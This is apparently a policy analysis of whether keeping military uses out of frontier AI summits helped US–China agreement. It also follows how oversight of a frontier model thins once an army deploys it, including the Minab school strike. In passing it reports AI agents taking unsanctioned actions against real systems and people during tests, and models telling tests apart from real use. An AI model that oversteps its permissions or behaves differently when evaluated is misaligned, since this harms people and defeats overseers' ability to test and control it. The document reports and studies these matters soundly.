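| Bletchley statement on safety testing | November 2023 | Civilian | 10 countries and the EU, with AI companies | Yes | Not in the session |
| Political Declaration, revised version | November 2023 | Military | 31 states besides the United States at first, over 50 later | Yes (sponsor) | No |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, with the statement of intent on safety science | May 2024 | Civilian | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Not in the session |
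| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | Civilian | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Military | About 60 of 96 states | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Civilian | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Military | 35 of 85 states at the close, 45 later | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Civilian | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

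Published counts of signatories to the same text often differ, mostly because governments kept signing after a summit closed. On the last day in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present had signed, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later RSIS counted 40. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, so support rose from about 41% to 53% of the number of states attending. India, which opened the next frontier AI summit eleven days after A Coruña, is not on the list.

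Counts of the states that had endorsed the Political Declaration by 1 November 2023 differ. Harris said 30 in her speech, while the written list has 31, or 32 if the United States is added.

REAIM's 2023 text had more than 50 endorsers according to RSIS, and about 60 according to Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The Japan Times reported that 60 of the 96 participating countries backed the 2024 text, and named China, Israel and Russia among those that did not. Russia's inclusion is odd because the organisers had not invited it.

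None of these differences changes whether either power joined.

### Comparing summits from the same year

In three of the four years, governments held both a frontier AI summit and a REAIM summit. Comparing summits held in the same year is fairer than comparing totals, because the same presidents were in office for both.

The United States and China both endorsed REAIM's Call to Action on military AI in February 2023, nine months before they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI. Clifford, the British prime minister's summit representative, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that all 28 countries had signed at Bletchley, "including, for the first time, the US and China", which was true of agreements on frontier AI but not of agreements on AI in general.

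In 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on frontier AI in May and one on military AI in September, and Britain co-hosted both. The United States endorsed both the ministers' statement in May and the military Blueprint in September. China attended both summits but endorsed neither text. The two summits had nearly the same hosts, and leaving out military use did not change whether either country endorsed the text.

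The two 2026 summits are much better evidence that leaving out military use wins agreement. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the military text in A Coruña, but about two weeks later, with no change of government in between, both joined the New Delhi declaration, which left out military use. However, the declaration required little of its signatories, and India had built the summit around development, a subject on which almost every government can say something positive.

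Supporters of the separation can also point to 1 November 2023, when China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse the Political Declaration, announced the same day. But the Political Declaration was an American project, and China might have stayed out of it whatever the subject.

### The Paris refusals

The Paris statement of February 2025 is the clearest case of a major power rejecting a text that left out military use. The United States refused to sign it, and so did Britain, which had started the summit series.

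Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who was in Paris, described the breakdown there in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025). He cites a report in *The Times* that American officials had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. Observers widely thought that wording on diversity and inclusion also put the new Trump administration off. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. None of these reported objections concerned armed forces, so governments can find plenty to disagree about even on a civilian agenda.

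The British reason mentioned national security, but it probably was not a complaint that France had left out defence. In the wording that RUSI prints, the government said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". At Bletchley, British officials had used "national security" to mean threats to the state. Three days after the Paris summit ended, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and described its work in much the same terms.

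Even on that reading, Britain's refusal counts against the view that governments sign more readily when a host removes the hard security questions. Britain said it wanted more on those questions. It also endorsed the 2024 and 2026 REAIM texts, so within about eighteen months it accepted two military texts and turned down a civilian one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a different lesson, which partly supports the separation. He thought it would be a mistake to combine extreme risks with diversity, inclusion and broader social harms at the next summit, because the result would be confused and watered down. He expected a narrower process for the most advanced models to win American support more easily, since it would not require regulation across the whole of society. The United States then joined a broad text in New Delhi, so its support did not depend on a narrow agenda. But he also wanted a substantive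 agreement, and wide support for a broad text does not show that a broad agenda can produce one. His narrow process would also need security experts, and he did not discuss whether it should cover military use.

### The Bletchley session without China

On the second day at Bletchley, the organisers divided both the subject and the participants. China's minister attended the ministers' meeting chaired by the technology secretary, but not Sunak's session on security testing.

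The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments in Sunak's session: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Ten companies took part, or nine if Google and Google DeepMind count as one, which may be why Clifford said nine. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates a frontier model before and after release. They planned to develop common methods and, where safe, to share results with other countries where a company would deploy the model.

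This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Clifford said companies should not test their models alone because they lack the most sensitive knowledge about cyber and biological threats, and because every month of testing sets them back against competitors.

When an MP asked whether China had refused to sign up, Clifford said there had been "no disagreement" and called the division "more a jurisdictional issue", because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. His explanation fits the plan to share results with countries where a model would be used.

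The guest list depended on trust as well as markets, though. India was at Bletchley and its people used the same Western models, but it was not in Sunak's session either. Clifford's account to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee explains its absence better than jurisdiction does. He described the participants as countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", and the testing as quite intrusive. He also said the organisers had judged early on that it would never be appropriate to have that conversation with China.

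Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the European Union issued the leaders' declaration and the plan to cooperate on safety science. So leaving out military uses was not enough to bring China into the more detailed work. The organisers still grouped governments by alliance once those governments wanted to examine models closely and share the results.

China did join one concrete project at Bletchley. Ministers from all 28 countries agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report on AI under Yoshua Bengio. The research was mostly public and each government could nominate an expert, usually from a university, so nobody had to give a rival access to a company's model. Supporters of leaving out military use can fairly count this as a success, and a more useful one than a signature on a general declaration.

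### Talks between the presidents

American and Chinese leaders have also taken up military AI outside these forums. On 16 November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse REAIM's Blueprint, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*, 2024).

Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called human control of the decision to use them "a good place to start" and thought the agreement showed that competitors could still manage risks responsibly. Each side gave up only something it had no plan to do. Still, the promise was about weapons, so the subject alone did not stop the two governments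 from agreeing.

Chinese analysts expected military AI to come up again under Donald Trump. Before his May 2026 meeting with Xi, some told the South China Morning Post that the presidents might discuss a communication channel for military AI risks, and possibly expand the nuclear understanding. By then the United States had used AI more extensively in its war with Iran than in any earlier war.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese government's list of results, published in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts both under its seventh item. A plan for the armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible appears in a separate paragraph after the list. Even in a meeting of only two governments, officials listed AI incidents separately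 from military crises.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's account that the two sides agreed to use the term "super intelligence," which Trump prefers to AI. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel or what each government would have to tell the other. If an AI system on a warship fired by mistake, the incident could fall under this channel, the military one, or both.

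Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the US and Chinese governments both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI valuable for global competition (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). She thought this made it very difficult for them to act forcefully together. She was speaking of AI in general, and the rivalry she described extends to civilian subjects, which weakens the idea that a summit host can avoid it by leaving out military uses.

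### What they agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes two versions of this, one in which humans take part in "any military decisions" and another in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

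These commitments are quite different. Suppose a commander launches a large operation and sends a drone that chooses its own targets. The second version would permit this because a human launched the operation. The first would not, if choosing a target counts as a military decision. Bessent also did not say what "involvement" means, so a single click of approval might satisfy either version.

The Chinese account does not mention the agreement. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but its report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not refer to military decisions. Voice of America noted that month that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to the headline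 on *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

So the public evidence for a military agreement in Shenzhen is one American minister's description. Bessent had just returned from the meeting and may well have been accurate, and Xi's phrase is broad enough to include armed forces. But if the agreement exists, both governments preferred not to publish it. That strengthens the case for keeping such talks away from a large summit, but not the claim that the two powers cannot talk about military AI at all.

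### Other explanations

The change of president explains American behaviour better than whether a text covers military use. The United States joined all seven of the texts in the table issued under Biden, civilian and military alike, but only one of the three issued under Trump. It also sponsored the UN General Assembly's military AI resolution in October 2024, then voted against its successor in December 2025. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That objection would apply to a civilian treaty as much as a military one.

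Relations between the United States and its allies also mattered in A Coruña. Horowitz and Kahn connect the fall in support with the rift between the United States and Europe, and report that both powers sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Governments that are unsure where they will stand with the United States hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. Delegates gave Dawn a similar explanation. This could explain why some middle-sized countries, as well as the United States, did not sign.

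China's record is more favorable to keeping military uses separate. Xi has led the country throughout, so a change of leader can't explain its choices. Since REAIM's first summit, China has joined three of the four civilian texts open to it (Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi) and none of the three military ones. The original argument for the separation was mainly that it would help get China to take part, and that looks reasonable given these figures.

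China may have declined to sign the military AI declaration at A Coruña partly because it objected to the forum. Li Chijiang of the Chinese foreign ministry told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that states should comply with humanitarian law. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the ministry's summary of his speech, much of which would fit in the declaration. Li also wanted the United Nations to play its proper role, and China later supported a new UN process on military AI.

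Geopolitechs summarises more reasons offered by Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*. According to Jin, China distrusted vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would lock in the advantage of Western countries that had started earlier. It also wanted freedom to develop its own military AI while it caught up. Jin's explanation of American motives, which includes a wish to contain rivals, is better evidence of Chinese opinion than of American policy. His account of China's motives is probably closer to the official view, but he was not speaking for the government.

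Jin thought both powers had found the text too general to be worth signing. But generality cannot explain much by itself, because both powers signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Clifford said had to stay "relatively high-level" to get everyone's agreement. Signing or refusing a general text has few consequences for a government, so the decision may depend on who is asking and on what else is happening between the governments at the time.

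Rivalry is a more serious explanation. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over restrictions on military AI (Dawn carried the interview). Jin used the same comparison and added that secrecy makes military rules very hard to verify. If they are right, military texts are harder to agree on because they are military, as supporters of the separation have long argued.

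### How much ten texts can show

There is very little statistical evidence that leaving out military use wins agreement. Of the eight texts open to both powers, four were civilian and four military. Both powers joined two of the civilian texts and one of the military ones. If those three joint endorsements had been distributed at random among the eight texts, the civilian group would have received more of them half the time. If China had signed the Blueprint in 2024, the two groups would have been equal.

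The cases were also not independent, because the same few governments wrote many of the texts and each host could see what had failed the last time. To avoid embarrassment, hosts remove wording they expect a major power to reject. Nobody outside the negotiations can count the proposals dropped this way.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no frontier AI summit has put a military item on its main agenda. All four military texts came from forums devoted to military AI, so they cannot show how China or the United States would react to one military session among several civilian ones. The Paris summit came closest, with separate military talks and a weapons declaration, and China still signed the main statement.

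## What oversight a frontier model meets once a military uses it

Critics of the separation argue that it leaves a gap, because civilian rules stop applying when an army starts using a model, and military rules begin too late to affect how a company builds one. The simplest way to check this is to follow one model from training to a battlefield.

Suppose an American company trains a large language model and offers it to the public in Europe. An EU country's defence ministry also buys the model, connects it to intelligence databases and uses it to rank possible targets, which officers approve or reject. The country has endorsed REAIM's Blueprint for Action and the Political Declaration, and belongs to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons. Some buyers have accepted fewer obligations, so any gap in oversight here probably exists for them too.

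*Illustration: one model at five stages*

| Stage | Applies | Silent | Exempts the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | REAIM; Political Declaration | Council of Europe convention, for most research |
| Testing before release | EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | REAIM; Political Declaration | Council of Europe convention, for most research |
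| Sale to the ministry | The company's contract and usage policy | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on military customers | EU AI Act, for a purely military system; Council of Europe convention |
| Integration into the targeting system | REAIM; Political Declaration; the ministry's own rules; perhaps a weapons review | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on military customers | EU AI Act; Council of Europe convention |
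| Use in an operation | International humanitarian law; REAIM; Political Declaration | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on military customers | EU AI Act; Council of Europe convention |

### Training and testing

The EU AI Act of 2024, which has the best-known military exemption of any AI law, excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But the exclusion covers *systems*, meaning finished products such as the ministry's targeting tool. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose *models*, which apply when a company puts a model on the EU market. The company in the example is therefore still bound by those duties even though one of its customers is an army.

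Under the EU AI Act, the company has to document the model and give information to businesses that build on it. If the model carries "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Oversight is different for a model made only for armed forces. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said that they refused less often when given classified material. Anthropic also said it had tested them as rigorously as its other models. European regulators cannot check the claim about testing, because Anthropic does not sell these models in Europe.

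California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A developer still has to consider what terrorists might do with its model, or what the model might do by itself, but does not have to treat a lawful American military operation as a risk.

In much of the world, a military exemption from AI rules frees a defence ministry from very few binding duties, because civilian bodies have so few themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction in its sample outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on the results. The sample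 excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments provide some of this oversight. Companies that signed them in Seoul promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to deploy the model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments contain no military exemption, so a company that keeps its promise will have assessed the model whoever buys it, although each company sets its own thresholds.

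The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI adds almost no oversight at this point. It leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Civilian testing can reveal information useful to an officer considering whether to give an AI agent access to a military network. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute tests models for civilian purposes, and it alone counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

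But a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evaluation gap" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and add that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use. A military headquarters is very different from the settings in which developers usually test models.

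The military exemption does little damage in these first two stages, because most of what the army buys is a model that its developer also had to examine for civilian customers. The weaknesses of that examination affect hospitals and banks too.

### The sale

Frontier developers sell to armed forces. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's contract covered prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning combat as well as office work. All four companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024.

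Those commitments do not require a company to treat a military customer differently from any other. The signatories promised to consider a model's foreseeable uses and misuses and the context they deploy it in, and one could read that as including war. But they did not promise to find out what a ministry intends to do with a model, or to tell anyone if they supply it with a modified version.

Neither European instrument covers the targeting tool in the example. The EU AI Act excludes it because it has no civilian purpose. The Act still covers products sold for both civilian and military purposes, so a company cannot escape the rules on translation software for the police by also selling it to the army. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence altogether. It is a little stricter on national security, where governments need not apply the convention but are still expected to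 respect international law and democratic institutions.

The remaining oversight comes from the contract and the company's usage policy. These can be strict, but they are private arrangements between a seller and a powerful buyer, and the seller can enforce them only where it can see how the model is used.

Two incidents from 2026 show how much the oversight of a model depends on the customer. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. But when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what role Claude had played in an American missile strike on an Iranian school, he did not know. The most likely reason for the difference is that companies can monitor their commercial services for abuse, while armed forces run models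 on classified networks.

A military can sometimes get a model without buying it, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists two command systems that had reached the demonstration stage by 2024: Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from the Chinese army. Both were built on Llama, a family of models that Meta releases for download. Meta had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but once a company has released a model for download, its conditions of use are the only obstacle to a foreign army using it.

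The gap in oversight therefore begins when the model is sold. A regulator can know a good deal about a model but have no right to know which militaries have it, which version they have, or what they use it for.

### Integration into a targeting system

The ministry connects the model to its databases, gives it instructions and perhaps retrains it on military material, so it may no longer behave as it did in the developer's tests. A language model that summarises recent documents accurately might, for example, treat a ten-year-old entry in a target database as current because nobody told it to check the date. A general test would not find this fault, because the fault depends on the database as much as on the model.

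Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile guided by a neural network clearly needs this review. A program that recommends targets to an officer is a harder case because it does not fire anything itself. A government could reasonably review it as part of a method of warfare, or classify it as office software and skip the review.

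Even a thorough review is limited as oversight, because the ministry's own lawyers usually carry it out and the protocol doesn't require a government to disclose the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

On paper, REAIM and the Political Declaration are more useful here because both cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. A ministry that followed their advice on testing and training would probably find the problem with the old database entry, but no outsider has the right to check whether it did.

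*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* concluded in 2025 that no binding standards governed how armed forces design, validate or deploy AI systems. Existing certification procedures were made for conventional equipment, which changes little after testing. An AI system can get worse as conditions change, or after technicians repeatedly adjust it for one place. For example, a targeting model that performs well in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

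According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, many of the governments that sent their views to the UN Secretary-General in 2025 wanted rules for the entire life of a military AI system, including its design, development and procurement. They also wanted the rules to address how armed forces apply AI, not the technology itself. Such rules work for a system an army orders from a defence contractor. The two aims are difficult to combine for a frontier model, because most of its design and development happens before it has any military application. Rules based on application would come too late to cover that work.

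Oversight has its largest gap once a military uses a frontier model. The developer may have tested the model and the defence ministry may have tested the finished system, but no outside body has a right to see the ministry's test, and nobody has to compare it with the developer's.

### The Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented case of a frontier model inside a military system. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform by the software company Palantir that gathers intelligence and helps select targets. Maven reportedly ran Claude. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 after a month.

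A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. Officers could have had longer than that to consider each target, because many people work on a target list at once and can begin before a war starts. But the system cut work on the list from hours to minutes, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

One of the first day's targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Torpey's account draws on a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. They described three failures: poor intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven.

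American databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base since about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it was unclear why.

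A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence the company's software was at fault and that Palantir "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and a person familiar with that work said they had already found some. Some users had wrongly assumed that the software already ran this kind of check. The new features show that such a check was feasible, though not that the old version malfunctioned.

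No public evidence shows that Claude had any part in choosing the school. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played. He also said that this kind of use did not break Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports that in November the Iranian government accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in its military operations. Iran is a party to the war, and its accusation adds little to the evidence about Minab.

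Amodei's answer shows a weakness in rules based on human approval. Humans presumably approved the strike on the school, so the rule was satisfied, but they lacked correct information and did not properly understand what the software had checked. A usage policy requiring someone to verify each target would have addressed the problem more directly, but Anthropic could not have enforced it on a network it could not see.

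The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents could not have helped much either, even if the war had involved a European army. A developer can report only the incidents it hears about, and it is unclear whether the duty covers a failure inside an exempt military system.

The strike is weaker evidence for a gap in the rules themselves. Humanitarian law applied in full, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had failed in that duty and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Political Declaration, which the United States sponsored, also covered almost exactly the mistake made at Minab. More than two years before the strike, it asked governments to train users to understand what a system can and can't do.

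The Pentagon also had specialists whose job was to prevent such mistakes, and more rules would not have replaced them. But it had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. Torpey reports that none of these specialists reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

Outsiders learned little about what happened. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked what role Maven and other AI tools had played. By September the Pentagon had given no public answer, citing its continuing investigation.

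Torpey describes another episode that bears more directly on general-purpose AI. An American special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. Developers and testing institutes have for years studied why language models invent facts, a weakness also seen in civilian use. In this case it could have caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers, even though nobody had used a weapon or broken any rule on autonomous weapons.

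Most of the evidence from the war concerns the people using the AI systems more than the systems themselves. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, added that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with success. If that is right, better tests of the model would have solved only part of the problem.

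### Research with the same exemption

The scientific report that the summits receive is the first place a diplomat would look to learn how frontier models perform in armed forces. Its 2026 edition covers general-purpose AI, and its scope statement doesn't exclude military use, but no chapter is devoted to the subject. Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable models, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy.

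Several of these chapters contain material an army could use. According to the chapters, attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI, so states do appear as a source of danger. The chapters also describe automation bias, the habit that officials blamed at Minab, as a risk to people's ability to make informed choices rather than as a military problem.

The first version of the report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), explained the omission more openly. It excluded military uses of narrow AI, such as autonomous weapons, because other forums covered them. That reason was sound for narrow systems but does not extend to general-purpose models that help select targets, which no other scientific body was studying for governments.

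A newer division of labour has made this worse. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the previous one, partly to complement the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report that the panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. Each body can therefore leave subjects to the other, but neither has to examine military use.

Independent researchers have also left out defence. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions did so partly because so many of the rules are unpublished, and it found exemptions like the EU's in a number of the civilian laws it covered. Leaving out defence is reasonable for a survey, but it means the research has the same gap as the laws.

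*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 World Internet Conference report by a group of mainly Chinese experts and companies, calls military applications "an important part of AI safety governance" but says it does not examine them, given its research focus. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had analysed the Paris summit for RUSI, co-led the work.

Some of its recommendations would suit an army well. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and ensure that humans can take over or shut the system down. The Political Declaration calls for much the same from armed forces. The experts also assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They looked only at civilian arrangements, so their findings don't show whether defence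 ministries do better or worse.

These omissions make it harder to develop an international standard for testing targeting assistants, because the standard would need evidence about how often such systems fail. The bodies best placed to collect that evidence have left the subject out. Secrecy only partly explains this, since the near-boarding of the Chinese ship and the Minab strike both became public within months.

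### Testing by ministries and institutes

Defence ministries have AI rules of their own, despite the exemptions for military uses. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI covers language models and requires staff to stop using a system that presents catastrophic risks. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and senior officials must review most of these weapons before the US armed forces develop or field them. In many countries, a civilian company can deploy a chatbot without meeting requirements this demanding.

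The American directive covers weapons, however, so an assistant that only recommends targets to a human does not need the senior review. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing might catch problems with such assistants, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that left it with about half its staff. How well a ministry's internal rules work depends on how many people apply them and how free those people are to report bad news, as the cuts to the civilian-harm teams also suggest.

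The government institutes that test frontier models have closer links to defence than the summit agendas suggest. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a task force on AI and national security that included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the national nuclear laboratories. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to keep working with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. When Britain renamed its own institute in February 2025, it announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence.

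Civilian testers and defence officials share staff, methods and presumably some classified results, which weakens the claim that the testers know nothing about military matters or that secrecy prevents them from working with defence officials. But the work is still mostly meant to find out what an enemy could do with a model. A commander who is about to rely on the model needs to know other things, such as whether it invents facts when its sources conflict or notices that a record is out of date.

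The testers could answer those questions too, and may already do so in private. No public rule requires a ministry to ask them, and neither institute can stop a ministry from deploying a system that did badly in tests.

### How much of the gap comes from the separation

The critics are right that a model gets less oversight after a ministry buys it. Their explanation for this is more convincing for the commitments and the research than for the laws.

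The exemptions in European law come from rules older than any AI summit. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excluded national defence. A military session at Bletchley or Seoul would not have changed either rule. The most important law on the battlefield already applies, and the failure at Minab was a failure to comply with it.

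The summits had more influence over the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies drafted for the Seoul meeting. The drafters could have added a short request that a company assess the version it supplies to an army and tell its home government about any safeguards it removes. A similar request could have gone into the mandate for the scientific report. Neither would have required China and the United States to agree on weapons limits.

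The military forums could have addressed the same gap by asking ministries, as buyers, to repeat their tests after integration and to report faults in the model to the developer. After a failure, the developer and the ministry each know only part of what went wrong, and either the summits or the military forums could have asked them to share what they know.
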